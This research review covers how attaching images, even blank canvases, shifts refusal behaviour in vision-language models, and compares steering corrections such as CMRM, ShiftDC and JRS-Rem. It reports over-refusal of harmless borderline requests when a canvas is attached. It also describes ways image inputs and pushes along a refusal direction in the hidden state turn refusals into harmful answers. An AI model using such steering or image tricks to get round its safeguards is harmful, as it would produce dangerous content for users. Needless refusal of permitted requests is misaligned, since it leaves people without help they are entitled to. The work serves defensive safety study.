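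The study also provides some evidence that noise affects a model partly because the model has rarely seen it. After further safety training on VLGuard, noise raised InternVL2-8B's rate by 12.2 points. After training on the researchers' own dataset, in which each image had a 70 per cent chance of having noise added, it raised the rate by only 4.6 points. The two datasets differ in other ways too, so the smaller rise may not come entirely from the noisy training images. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, noise changed the rate by less than 3 points after either kind of training.

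### One fixed image or a fresh one for each request

Zhang and colleagues used the same image file for every request, so the image could not carry information about any particular request. With only one image, however, 100 answers give a precise estimate for that image but no information about how much similar images differ in their effect.

Suppose that images of the same type differ in their effect with a standard deviation of τ, and that the remaining variation in each request's outcome has a standard deviation of σ. With n requests, the variance of the estimated average effect for that type is roughly

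τ² + σ²/n with one fixed image, and (τ² + σ²)/n with a fresh image for each request.

More requests reduce only the second part of the first expression. The uncertainty from having chosen one image remains however large the test is.

The repeats roughly show how much this matters. Flash-Lite refused 62, 71 and 57 per cent of requests with the three caption images, a standard deviation of about 7 points. With 100 requests, the sampling error of a rate near 60 per cent is only about 5 points. Random variation between runs probably explains little of the spread, because Flash-Lite gave identical answers to all 200 requests when the researchers reran another test. GPT-4o-mini's rates with the three drawings were within 2 points of each other, so a single drawing would have served almost as well for that model.

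Using a new image for each request needn't sacrifice much control. If a tester assigns photographs to requests at random, the two aren't systematically related, but an occasional pair will match by chance, such as a photograph of a phone and a request about breaking into one. The tester could remove these pairs by using CLIP to score how well each picture fits its request, as Wei and colleagues did to rank their pictures. Pure noise has no content that could match a request, so generating a new pattern each time adds almost no work. A plain blank is the same image every time unless the tester varies its colour or size.

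If each request gets a fresh image, though, the tester can't tell whether an unusual answer came from the request or the picture. Pairing every request with each of several images, as in the repeats above, avoids this problem and shows how much the images differ in their effect, although three of each type are too few to estimate that spread precisely. Each added image also increases the number of answers to collect.

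## What else in the prompt changes when an image is attached?

Attaching an image also adds special markers, makes the input longer and, in some models, removes the system message. Any of these could change how often a model refuses. In their September 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues tested several such explanations on Qwen3-VL-8B and found that none accounted for most of its extra refusals. They didn't run the same tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B or Pixtral-12B, the two models that became less cautious when given a blank image.

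### The same request with and without an image

Before a request reaches the language model, software inserts it into a prompt template made of fixed text and special tokens, which are markers with set functions such as showing where the user's message ends. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, each model learned one format in training, and that format depends on the model's language backbone. A tester who uses the wrong format could weaken a model's refusals before attaching any image. Both Wei and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used the template supplied with each model, which should prevent this.

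Towards Data Science's *Create your vision chat assistant with LLaVA* gives a template for LLaVA-1.5. It includes a message with an image and a later one without, so the two forms can be compared:

| Part of the prompt | Request alone | Request with an image |
|---|---|---|
| Opening text | A description of a chat between "a curious user" and a helpful, polite assistant | The same |
| Label for the user | Present | Present |
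| Image | Nothing | A start marker, the image tokens and an end marker |
| Request | "Explain how to break into a phone." | The same |
| Label for the assistant | Present | Present |

The image version differs only by the block in the third row. The difference seems just as small in Qwen3-VL-8B. Zhang and colleagues report that a 512 by 512 canvas adds 258 tokens to its prompt, 256 of them image tokens. The other two probably mark the start and end of the image, since a smaller and a larger canvas also each add two tokens beyond their image tokens.

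Two markers could still matter. In training, they appear mainly beside ordinary questions about pictures, so they might act as a cue that the task is harmless. In a model with more safety training on images, they might have the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the markers without an image.

The position of the image can also vary. SambaNova, a company that hosts models, has a documentation page titled *llava 7b* that lists two templates for the same model, one with the image before the request and one with it after.

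The order of the image and the request matters because these language models process a prompt from start to finish, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If the image comes first, it can affect how the model represents every word of the request. If it comes last, the model processes the request as it would without an image, but the image separates the request from the answer. Two research groups could therefore attach the same white square to the same request and get different results because they placed it differently. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the order.

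### System messages that disappear

In some templates, attaching an image changes more than the image block. Meta's early template for its 2024 Llama 3.2 Vision models left out the system block when there was an image, and stopped with an error if the request also contained a system message. It otherwise resembled the template for the text-only Llama 3.1.

A prompt posted in the forum thread *Unexpected Output from Official Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct Example Code* has no system prompt. It starts with the user's message, which contains the image marker followed by the request. In another thread, *Getting errors with multimodal model*, a developer's request to a hosted 90-billion-parameter version failed until they removed the system prompt.

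In *Update chat template*, Hugging Face employee pcuenq later changed the template to accept a system message with an image, but only if the user supplied the message. A member of Meta's Llama team on Hugging Face still advised against using a system message with an image unless the request also specified tools.

With the early template, a tester couldn't give the model the same safety instructions with and without an image. Removing them from the image request would have let it run, but any change in refusals could then have come from the missing instructions. Even a tester who wrote no system message would have compared a prompt with a system block to one without. The DeepLearning.AI lesson *multimodal prompting* describes the image prompt as the text prompt plus one image token, which is correct only if the system block stays the same.

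This problem does not affect the noise experiment on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, because every condition in it included an image. None of the main blank-image results come from this model family either. Those results could still have a similar problem if a template or hosting service changes the prompt in ways the tester never sees. For example, a reply in *Qwen 3 VL System Prompt*, a thread on the forum of the model-serving program vLLM, suggests changing Qwen3-VL's default template to handle more than one system message. If a tester adds a second one, it may never reach the model. Testers could check for this on a self-hosted model by printing the finished prompt for both conditions, but commercial services don't usually show it.

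### How much a system message can matter

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of system messages in Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose refusals hardly changed with a blank canvas. They sent it 100 borderline requests under four conditions. None included an image:

| System message | Requests refused | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | |
| An instruction to respond to the text of the request | 24% | +10 |
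| The same instruction, after a sentence calling any attached file a meaningless placeholder | 40% | +16 |
| The same message, with "image" instead of "file" | 39% | −1 |

The first row had no system message at all, rather than an empty one, because a provider might treat an empty message differently.

A bland instruction to respond to the text raised refusals by 10 percentage points (p = 0.013). If Flash's prompt template had dropped this instruction whenever an image was attached, the refusal rate could have fallen from 24 to 14 per cent for that reason alone. A tester would probably have concluded that the image made the model less cautious.

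Mentioning an attached file raised refusals by another 16 points (p = 0.0015). Replacing "file" with "image" made almost no difference, as 12 requests became refusals and 13 stopped being refusals. This rules out an effect of the word "image" larger than about 11 points in Flash, so the model was not simply reacting to a word associated with pictures.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the 16-point rise as a response to being told that an attachment exists. But the message only mentioned "any file attached" to the request, which doesn't imply that there was one. The added sentence also made the message longer and rather odd, and they didn't test an equally long sentence about something else. The experiment therefore shows that mentioning an attachment can increase refusals without an image, but it doesn't show why.

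### Asking the model to ignore the image

The same wording problem complicates a test of whether a developer can switch the attachment effect off. Zhang and colleagues added a system message telling the model to disregard the canvas as a meaningless placeholder and answer as if no image were attached. The refusal rates on borderline requests were:

| Model | No image | Canvas | Canvas with instruction to ignore it |
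|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 64% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% | 43% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 34% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 14% | 47% |

The instruction reduced refusals by 12 points in Claude (p = 0.0018) and 7 in GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.039). The 6-point drop in Flash-Lite was not statistically significant. All three models still refused far more than they did without an image, so confusion about what the canvas was for is unlikely to explain the whole effect. In Flash, the instruction raised refusals by 33 points over the canvas alone.

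The figures don't show how much of the attachment effect remained, though, because the no-image condition had no system message. Measuring that would require comparing two prompts with the same instruction, one with a canvas and one without. The instruction itself may have caused some of the refusals in Claude's 52 per cent, as it evidently did in Flash. If so, it reduced the effect of the canvas by more than 12 points.

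### Separating an image from a mention of one

Zhang and colleagues did include all four combinations in a test of Qwen3-VL-8B. They sent the same 100 borderline requests with and without a canvas, and with and without a system message that mentioned an image. They worded the message so that it was true in either case:

| | No mention of an image | Mention of an image |
|---|---|---|
| No image attached | 51% | 59% |
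| Canvas attached | 81% | 79% |

Without a mention of an image, attaching the canvas raised refusals by 30 points. With the same mention in both conditions, attaching it raised refusals by 20 points. In that comparison, 20 requests became refusals and none changed the other way (p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁶). The mention therefore can't explain most of the effect in this model.

The mention may still have a smaller effect. When it was added on its own, refusals rose by 8 points, with 12 requests newly refused and 4 no longer refused (p = 0.077). With only 16 changed outcomes, the difference had to be about 10 points to be significant. The result also combines the effect of mentioning an image with the effect of having any system message, and having any system message was enough to change refusals in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

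The attachment effect was 10 points smaller when the prompt mentioned an image. This might mean that the mention and the canvas act partly through the same cue, so adding one does less when the other is already there. But the difference depends on two small changes, neither significant on its own, and Zhang and colleagues don't treat it as a finding.

### Input length

A white canvas can add thousands of tokens to a prompt, and a model might refuse more often simply because its input is longer. To test this on Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang and colleagues padded 100 borderline requests with a neutral sentence that didn't mention images or attachments. They repeated the sentence 3, 13 or 110 times to match three sizes of canvas, and used the same requests in every condition. The model refused 54 per cent of the unpadded requests.

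| Tokens added as text | Refused with text padding | Tokens added by canvas | Refused with canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 47% | 66 | 73% |
| 273 | 50% | 258 | 76% |
| 2,310 | 54% | 2,306 | 86% |

Text padding never raised refusals above the unpadded rate. With the longest padding, the model answered 33 requests that it refused with the canvas, and refused only one that it answered with the canvas (p = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹). Length alone doesn't explain why this model refused more often with the canvas.

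Input length might partly explain why larger canvases have a larger effect. Between the shortest and longest inputs, refusals rose by 13 points with the canvas and by 7 points with text. If the increase with text is real, length could account for about half of the increase with canvas size. But the increase with text may well be chance, since only 13 requests changed outcome, 10 of them towards refusal (p = 0.09). Either way, even the smallest canvas led to 26 points more refusals than text of about the same length.

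A single repeated sentence is also unusual padding. It may have little effect on the model, whereas a long article on an unrelated subject might affect refusals differently. The result applies directly only to Qwen3-VL-8B, because Zhang and colleagues did not pad the text for the hosted models, which may respond differently to long prompts.

### Changes to the wording

The controls above kept the request fixed. Many studies of harmful pictures instead word the request more mildly when they attach the picture. Wei and colleagues object that the model may then comply because of the milder wording rather than the picture.

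Their own results show how much the wording can matter. They tested three models with pictures that combined a generated scene with the harmful keyword, using either the full harmful request or a harmless rewording as the text. The figures are attack success rates:

| Model | HADES, harmful text | HADES, harmless text | MM-SafetyBench, harmful text | MM-SafetyBench, harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
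| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9% | 67.0% | 81.4% | 67.2% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7% | 66.8% | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7% | 67.7% | 73.1% | 47.7% |

(MM-SafetyBench is another set of harmful requests paired with pictures.)

The original and harmless wordings were both tested with the same kind of image, so attaching an image can't explain the differences between them. On HADES, the harmless wording raised InternVL's attack success by 36 points. A tester who compared the original wording without an image to the harmless wording with one might have attributed those 36 points to the image.

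In the other five comparisons, harmless wording lowered attack success by 5 to 25 points. Milder wording may make refusal less likely, but the model must then work out the harmful aim from the picture, and if it fails, it can't give the harmful answer. Which effect matters more seems to depend on the model and the requests. The harmless versions in the two datasets also come from different sources, so rewriting quality may explain some of the difference between InternVL's results.

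Researchers therefore can't correct for rewording by subtracting a standard amount. They need to keep the text identical. The main blank-image tests do this, so Wei and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to them.

### Captions as a text-only baseline

Some studies use a written caption as their text-only baseline, which adds words to the prompt. The results of Liu and colleagues for LLaVA-1.5-7B show how this choice changes the attachment effect:

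| Requests | Unsafe rate, request alone | Unsafe rate, with caption | Effect of blank image against request alone | Effect of blank image against caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakLLMs | 12.73% | 4.85% | +11.21 | +19.09 |
| VLSafe | 1.91% | 5.52% | +54.96 | +51.35 |

On JailbreakLLMs, adding a caption reduced unsafe answers from 42 to 16 out of 330. The captions described ordinary photographs, so they contained no information about safety. They may have distracted the model from the jailbreak instructions or led it to write about the scene instead.

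Using captions as the baseline would give an attachment effect of 19 points on these prompts, compared with 11 when the baseline is the request alone. On VLSafe, the caption baseline would make the effect look slightly smaller. Captions are useful for testing whether a picture's meaning matters, but they shouldn't replace the request alone as the baseline.

### Filters and other processing by the provider

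Commercial services may also resize an image, extract its text, or filter the request before the model receives it. These steps could produce an attachment effect that doesn't come from the model.

Blank canvases help test one of these possibilities. A filter that scans pictures for harmful writing would find nothing in a white square, or in the line drawing that Zhang and colleagues also used. But a provider could apply stricter rules to every request with an image, and a blank canvas would trigger those rules just as a photograph would.

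Zhang and colleagues tested whether hosting changed the results by running Gemma-3-12B both through Amazon's Bedrock service and on their own server with vLLM. The weights were the same, so any difference would have to come from the surrounding software.

| Condition | Amazon Bedrock | Own server | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 6% | 5% | +1 (−2.5 to +5.1) |
| Blank canvas, 1024 × 768 | 13% | 12% | +1 (−2.2 to +4.5) |
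| Blank strip, 1024 × 141 | 13% | 12% | +1 (−2.2 to +4.5) |
| Strip with a typed caption | 6% | 9% | −3 (−8.0 to +1.0) |

The blank images raised refusals by 7 points on both systems. Hosting therefore didn't create the effect in Gemma, at least on this service. But the effect is small, and the intervals include differences of 4 or 5 points between the systems when a blank image is attached. The comparison also can't rule out filters at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which run their own services.

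Repeating the comparison with Qwen3-VL-8B would be more informative because its attachment effect is about four times as large. But Bedrock offered Qwen3-VL only in a 235-billion-parameter version, which was too large for the researchers to run themselves. Serving software resizes images before encoding them, which changes the number of image tokens, so another host might give the model a different input from the same canvas. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking the host's token count for each condition before comparing refusals.

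The effect was large in Qwen3-VL-8B, which ran on a server without a filter, but that doesn't show how much filters contributed to the increases in Claude and the other hosted models.

### What still changes together

Zhang and colleagues list four things that change when someone attaches an image: the provider's processing, the request format, the use of the image encoder, and the number of image tokens. They could not separate any of these in the hosted models.

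For Qwen3-VL-8B, they argue that three can be set aside. There is no provider. The format is the same and the encoder runs for every canvas, so neither can explain why a large canvas causes more refusals than a small one. This reasoning is sound for the difference between canvases, which is all they claim, but it doesn't apply to the increase that all canvases share. In the padding experiment, the smallest canvas raised refusals by 19 points over the request alone, and that increase could still depend on the markers, the image tokens, or both.

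The effects of the encoder and the image tokens are especially hard to separate, because the encoder affects the language model only through the vectors it produces. Inserting the markers without an image, or replacing the image tokens with the same number of other vectors, would require changing how the model normally works.

### The older LLaVA results

The padding, mention, ignore-instruction and serving-system tests all measured refusals of harmless requests, mostly in models that a canvas made more cautious. None measured harmful answers, so they can't rule out the same confounds in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which gave about twice as many harmful answers with a canvas in Zhang and colleagues' test.

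That test's design rules out some of them. The request text was identical in both conditions, so rewording can't explain the rise. The test also used no added system message or commercial filter.

Input length may still be a factor. Liu and colleagues' captions raised LLaVA's unsafe rate on VLSafe far less than a blank image did, but a caption is usually much shorter than the image tokens it replaces, so this only partly tests the effect of length. An older model with little safety training might lose track of a harmful request's context in a long input, even if Qwen3-VL-8B does not. The effects of the image markers and the order of image and text are also untested in LLaVA. The Qwen3-VL-8B results are a poor guide to how any of these factors affect LLaVA, because the same white canvas made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse more and LLaVA refuse less.

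## What do the model's internal representations show about the effect of an image?

Attaching an image, even a blank one, shifts a model's internal state away from the one the same text produces alone. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and similar models, undoing part of this shift restores many refusals. Researchers disagree about why the shift reduces refusals. The model might represent a harmful request as harmless when an image is attached, or it might still represent the request as harmful but not refuse it.

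### Hidden states and directions

A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers (32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). Each layer produces a hidden state for every token, which is a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers usually study the hidden state of the prompt's last token because it can contain information from the whole prompt and the model uses it to choose the first word of the answer.

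The numbers in a hidden state work like coordinates, so subtracting the text-only state from the state with an image gives the shift that the image caused. Researchers then measure how much of that shift lies along a particular direction, such as the one from refusing to complying. To find that direction, they average the hidden states for each kind of response and subtract the refusal average from the compliance average.

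Suppose that a hidden state had only two coordinates. An image causes a shift of (3, 1), and the direction from refusing to complying is (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. The projection of the shift onto this direction is

3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6,

so the image moves the state 2.6 units towards complying. To remove that movement, we subtract 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8), or (1.56, 2.08), from the shift. This leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has a projection of zero. The remainder may include useful information about what the image shows.

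Dividing the projection by the length of the shift, about 3.16, gives a cosine similarity of 0.82. A shift that points exactly along the direction would have the maximum similarity, 1. Two random vectors with thousands of coordinates would have a similarity very close to 0, so even 0.2 can be meaningful.

### Inputs with and without an image

Liu and colleagues compared hidden states for the five forms of input in their behavioural tests: the request alone, with a caption, and with a blank, noisy or original image. They took the last token's hidden state from the top layer and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Plotting the states along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional map.

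In all three models, inputs with an image occupied a different region of the map from text-only inputs. Even blank and noisy images moved the model's internal state to the same side as the original photographs, while captions describing those photographs left it near other text. The gap was clearer for VLSafe than for JailbreakLLMs, and blank images also weakened refusal more on VLSafe.

The maps alone don't show that the gap weakens refusal, because a model that refused more with a blank image might produce the same two regions. An image adds hundreds of vectors to the input, so some change in the hidden states is expected. The maps also contain no harmless requests, so they can't show whether an image makes harmful requests look more like harmless ones.

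### A correction based on a meaningless image

To find out whether the shift matters, Liu and colleagues tried to reverse it. Their method, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), runs each request once alone and once with a meaningless image, then uses the difference to correct the state produced by the real picture:

h* = h_image + α(h_text − h_control),

where each h is a hidden state and α sets the strength of the correction. One version calculates the difference separately for each request. The other uses a single vector for all requests, estimated from a fifth of each test set plus some ordinary questions about pictures. (Setting aside that fifth probably explains why some of the VLSafe results match 888 requests instead of 1,110.)

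The table shows unsafe rates before and after the per-request correction:

| Requests | Model | Request alone | Blank image | Blank, corrected | Original picture | Original, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSafe | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.91% | 56.87% | 1.24% | 61.53% | 3.15% |
| VLSafe | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.68% | 38.51% | 2.25% | 31.80% | 0.79% |
| VLSafe | ShareGPT4V | 4.13% | 52.36% | 5.52% | 57.09% | 1.46% |
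| JailbreakLLMs | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.73% | 23.94% | 4.17% | 21.52% | 4.55% |
| JailbreakLLMs | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 3.03% | 16.29% | 6.06% | 12.42% | 3.03% |
| JailbreakLLMs | ShareGPT4V | 10.23% | 23.86% | 6.06% | 19.32% | 1.14% |

On VLSafe, the correction cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate with the original pictures from 61.53 to 3.15 per cent, and the single vector cut it to 5.41 per cent. The original pictures were real photographs, but the correction came from a blank image. This fits the behavioural finding that a blank image weakened the model's refusals almost as much as a photograph did.

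The results for blank images are less informative than they look. If the control is the same blank image and α is 1, the formula replaces the last token's state with the text-only state. The model should then behave much as it does without an image, whatever originally made it stop refusing.

On JailbreakLLMs, however, LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate with a corrected blank image was 4.17 per cent, well below the 12.73 per cent for the request alone. A correction that only restored the text-only state shouldn't have lowered the rate that far. The correction probably also made the model more cautious or damaged some answers, which the judge would then have marked as safe. The image tokens also remain available as the model writes the rest of its answer, so the two conditions differ even after the correction.

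A vector estimated only from VLSafe also reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate with the original pictures on JailbreakLLMs, from 21.52 to 6.06 per cent. The correction therefore isn't specific to the requests used to estimate it.

### A contradiction over the sign

The published equations disagree about which way to move the hidden state. Equation 3 adds h_text − h_control, as above. The paper then defines this same difference as a vector v, but equation 6 subtracts it:

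h_aligned = h_image − v.

The contradiction between equations 3 and 6 appears in the October 2024 preprint by Liu and colleagues and remains in the version published in 2025 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Suppose the model's state has only one coordinate, which is 0 for text alone and 3 when a blank image is added. For the blank input, equation 3 returns the state to 0, but equation 6 moves it to 6, twice as far from the text-only state as it was before.

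The experiments most likely used the sign in equation 3. A map in the ACL version's appendix shows corrected states moving closer to the text-only ones, which wouldn't happen with equation 6. The sign is also ambiguous in the single-vector version, because PCA can return the same direction with either sign. Anyone repeating the work should check that the corrected states move towards the text-only ones before measuring refusals.

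### Does an image make a harmful request look safe?

Liu and colleagues' shift combines everything that an image changes. In a February 2025 preprint, Zou and colleagues looked for a safety-related component, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They argue that images move hidden states towards those the model associates with safe requests, so the model underestimates the harm in a request.

The study used 160 harmful instructions from MM-SafetyBench and 160 harmless ones from LLaVA's training data, each with three styles of picture. The text-only version replaced each picture with a caption written by the model. The study then trained a probe, a linear classifier, to tell harmful from harmless inputs using the hidden states at each layer.

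In the middle layers, probes trained and tested on text distinguished harmful from harmless inputs with about 90 per cent accuracy. Probes trained and tested on inputs with pictures were about 65 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A probe trained on text and tested on inputs with pictures was about 60 per cent accurate. It labelled about 95 per cent of the harmless inputs as safe, but also about 70 per cent of the harmful ones.

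Zou and colleagues defined the safety direction as the model's average state for harmless text minus its average state for harmful text. They compared this direction with the shift in the model's state from captions to pictures. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.7 for harmful inputs that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused.

The researchers also paired the harmful text inputs with a blank image as a control. The representations again shifted towards the safe side, and some of the attacks succeeded. The researchers chart the size of the shift and the attack success rate, but in the text they report only that both were positive. Their notation implies that the harmful captions stayed in the text input. If so, the blank image was the only addition, and the result supports the idea that attaching any image can cause the shift. If they dropped the captions, some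 requests would have lost their harmful meaning and looked safer for that reason.

Their correction, ShiftDC, removes the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction:

ĥ = h_image − [(m·s)/‖s‖²]s,

where m is now the shift for the individual input. This is the same removal as in the two-coordinate example, except that s can have any length. With pictures that combined a scene and written words, it reduced LLaVA's attack success on illegal activities from 78.3 to 7.2 per cent. The text-only rate was 10.2 per cent.

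ShiftDC reduced average attack success across all 13 MM-SafetyBench topics only from 70.5 to 43.6 per cent. Five of the topics cover political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial or health advice, where the keyword method counted almost every answer as harmful with or without ShiftDC. These five topics are a poor test of whether ShiftDC restores refusal of clearly harmful requests.

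A larger problem for the explanation is that the harmful part of these requests was in the picture. The probes could therefore have had low accuracy because the model understood the pictures poorly, rather than because images tend to make requests seem safer.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Wei and colleagues raised this objection and kept the harmful request in the text. They propose that the model recognises the harm, but the image moves it into a state in which it doesn't refuse. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B.

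A PCA map of LLaVA's nineteenth layer shows three groups: harmless inputs, harmful inputs that the model refused, and harmful inputs that it answered. The first principal component separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, and the second separated the refused harmful inputs from the answered ones. The answered harmful inputs were not close to the harmless group, which suggests that the images did not simply make harmful requests look harmless to the model.

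The separation also appeared when all the coordinates were used, so it wasn't just an artefact of flattening the states onto a map. Harmful inputs that the model answered formed a cluster around their own average, and probes identified all three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. The other two models gave similar results.

As a second piece of evidence, Wei and colleagues found warnings in a substantial share of harmful answers, even when the harmful part of the request was only in the picture. A model that gives instructions for hacking and adds that hacking is illegal appears to have detected the harm.

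Their method probably overstates how common warnings are. It searches for words such as "illegal" and "unethical", but also for phrases such as "please note that" and "it is essential to", which are common in ordinary instructions. Their printed hacking answer includes the advice that "it is essential to cover your tracks to avoid detection", which the search would count as a safety warning. That answer also ends with a real warning, so its final label would be right, but other answers may contain these phrases without any real warning. However, the researchers limited most answers to 128 tokens, which could have cut off some real warnings at the end.

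A late warning is also weak evidence about whether the model had detected the harm when it decided whether to refuse. By the time the warning appears, the model has also processed several steps of its own hacking instructions, so it could have detected the harm in its answer without having detected it in the request. Warnings may also be rarer with control images, as in the phishing example, where a blank canvas removed LLaVA's opening warning.

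### Why the probes gave different results

The two research groups reached opposite conclusions about LLaVA-1.5-7B. With images attached, one group's probes could barely separate harmful from harmless inputs, while the other's separated them almost perfectly. Differences in the data could explain most of this disagreement.

The text in Wei and colleagues' data stated the harmful aim, so a probe could use the wording, whereas a probe on Zou and colleagues' data had to rely on what the model had extracted from the picture. Both accounts could be right about the requests each paper tested, because models may recognize harm when it is stated in the text but miss it when it is only in the image.

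The near-perfect probes may also have learned something other than harm. The 3,000 harmless inputs came from LLaVA's training data and were mostly questions about the picture, while the 7,290 harmful ones came from HADES and MM-SafetyBench and used generated scenes and pictures of words. A probe could separate the two sets by topic, phrasing or picture style. Zou and colleagues had the same mismatch in their sources, but they made harmless versions in each picture style, which removed some of these differences.

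A better comparison would use OR-Bench's borderline prompts as the harmless requests, with the same images in both groups. If a probe still separated the two groups, that would be much stronger evidence that the model represents harm itself.

This problem doesn't apply to the separation between refusals and harmful answers, since both groups contained harmful requests. The model may still have answered some topics or picture styles more often than others. But Wei and colleagues estimated the direction between the two groups from three datasets and three types of picture and got similar results, with cosine similarities above 0.7, so the direction is unlikely to reflect only one topic.

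### Changing the hidden state in both directions

To show that the direction affects refusal, Wei and colleagues intervened on it. They defined it at each layer as

d = (μ_answered − μ_refused)/‖μ_answered − μ_refused‖,

where μ is the average hidden state for each group of harmful inputs. The projection of the image's shift onto this direction is

s = (h_image − h_text)·d.

(Here s is a single number, not the safety direction above.) Their correction, JRS-Rem, then subtracts this part:

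ĥ = h_image − s·d, if s/‖h_image − h_text‖ > 0.2.

The correction changes the state only if enough of the shift points towards complying. In the two-coordinate example, the cosine similarity of 0.82 is above the threshold, so the correction would remove the 2.6 units and leave the rest. The correction happens just before the model generates the first token of its answer.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, with pictures that combined a generated scene and the harmful keyword, stronger removal steadily reduced attack success:

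| Change to the hidden state | HADES | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% |
| Remove 50% of the projection | 46.2% | 52.5% |
| Remove 80% | 20.3% | 19.4% |
| Remove all of it | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| Remove an equal amount along a random direction | 84.2% | 81.7% |

The random direction controls for the possibility that any large disturbance would stop a model from giving useful harmful answers. A disturbance of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect.

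The researchers also did the opposite, pushing the hidden state along d for requests that LLaVA had originally refused. Between 67.7 and 80.1 per cent of the refusals became harmful answers, depending on the strength of the push. Random pushes of the same size changed at most 1.6 per cent. The images and text stayed the same, so the change in hidden state must have caused the change in behaviour.

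The removal experiment returns the state's position along d to where it would be without an image. This alone prevents most of the harmful answers. So besides showing that the direction can control refusal, the experiment suggests that much of the image's effect on refusal depends on moving the state along d, at least for these harmful pictures.

The experiments don't explain why an image shifts the model's internal state. The cause could be that the input is unfamiliar, although pure noise caused the smallest shift towards complying in the graded-noise experiment. Training on harmless questions about pictures could also have taught the model that a helpful answer usually follows an image, and a picture's harmful content could add to either effect. All of these could shift the state in the same direction, and removing the shift would then restore refusal whatever the cause.

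The same limit applies to CMRM and ShiftDC. CMRM's success fits Liu and colleagues' distribution-shift explanation, but its correction would work equally well if the movement were a learned response to images.

### Comparing the corrections

Wei and colleagues also tested the other two corrections on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first two columns give attack success with the same combined pictures. The last three give scores on tests of ordinary ability, where higher is better:

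| Correction | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% | 32.1 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |
| CMRM | 74.5% | 48.7% | 15.3 | 45.2 | 679.8 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9% | 45.7% | 30.0 | 64.1 | 1573.0 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 11.7% | 31.6 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |

On HADES, removing the safety direction reduced the rate of harmful answers by only 12 percentage points, while removing the refusal direction with JRS-Rem reduced it by more than 72. This supports the view that LLaVA's main failure occurs after recognition. But the comparison favors JRS-Rem, because its direction is the difference between answering and refusing, so changing it should affect refusal whatever happened earlier. JRS-Rem could therefore work better even if the image first weakened recognition, which then weakened refusal.

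The results for ShareGPT4V are closer. ShiftDC reduced its attack success rate on HADES from 71.7 to 26.5 per cent, and JRS-Rem reduced it to 2.1 per cent. The safety direction evidently matters a lot in that model, although its backbone is from the same family as LLaVA's. The balance between failed recognition and failed refusal may therefore vary even between similar models. Wei and colleagues don't report the angle between the two directions, which would show how far the corrections overlap.

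JRS-Rem left more harmful answers when the harm was only in the picture. It reduced LLaVA's attack success rate on HADES from 67.0 to 35.3 per cent for these requests, compared with a final rate of 12.4 per cent for requests with explicit text. The model may not have recognised the harm in some of the remaining cases, and a correction aimed at refusal wouldn't fix that. InternVL-Chat-19B didn't follow this pattern, as its rate fell from 67.7 to 3.6 per cent.

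The poor results for CMRM need an independent repeat. Its creators reported that the per-request version lowered LLaVA's ScienceQA score by about 2 points, compared with almost 19 points in the table. The different pictures and requests used to measure safety don't explain this gap, because both studies used ScienceQA to measure ability. Wei and colleagues describe CMRM as subtracting a vector, which would be correct only if the vector pointed from text to image. The sign contradiction could have affected their version, although nothing in the paper confirms this.

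The corrections also work best at different layers. On LLaVA, CMRM worked best when it changed all 32 layers, with an unsafe rate of 4.32 per cent on VLSafe, compared with 16.94 per cent when it changed only layers 5 to 24. ShiftDC worked best when it started in the middle layers and worst when it started at the first. Zou and colleagues suggest that early layers don't yet have a clear direction for safety. CMRM doesn't depend on such a direction because it reverses the whole shift.

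### Effects on harmless requests

A correction that makes refusal easier could also make a model refuse harmless requests. JRS-Rem barely changed the ability scores because most harmless inputs did not reach its threshold. Their cosine similarity with the refusal-to-answer direction was usually below 0.1, compared with more than 0.3 for harmful requests that LLaVA answered. When the researchers applied the correction without the threshold, LLaVA's ScienceQA score fell from 64.0 to 59.3.

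Zou and colleagues checked for false alarms by asking each corrected model whether ordinary requests were harmful. ShiftDC raised the share of requests that the models wrongly labelled as harmful by at most 1.6 percentage points. The test measured the models' stated judgement, not whether they would refuse the requests, and nearly all the requests were far from sensitive subjects.

These papers report no tests of the three corrections on borderline requests. The harm would be most likely to appear with those requests, because a blank canvas made several newer models refuse them more often while leaving refusals of ordinary requests almost unchanged. A borderline request may also produce a larger shift along the refusal direction than a science question does, so JRS-Rem's threshold might not protect it.

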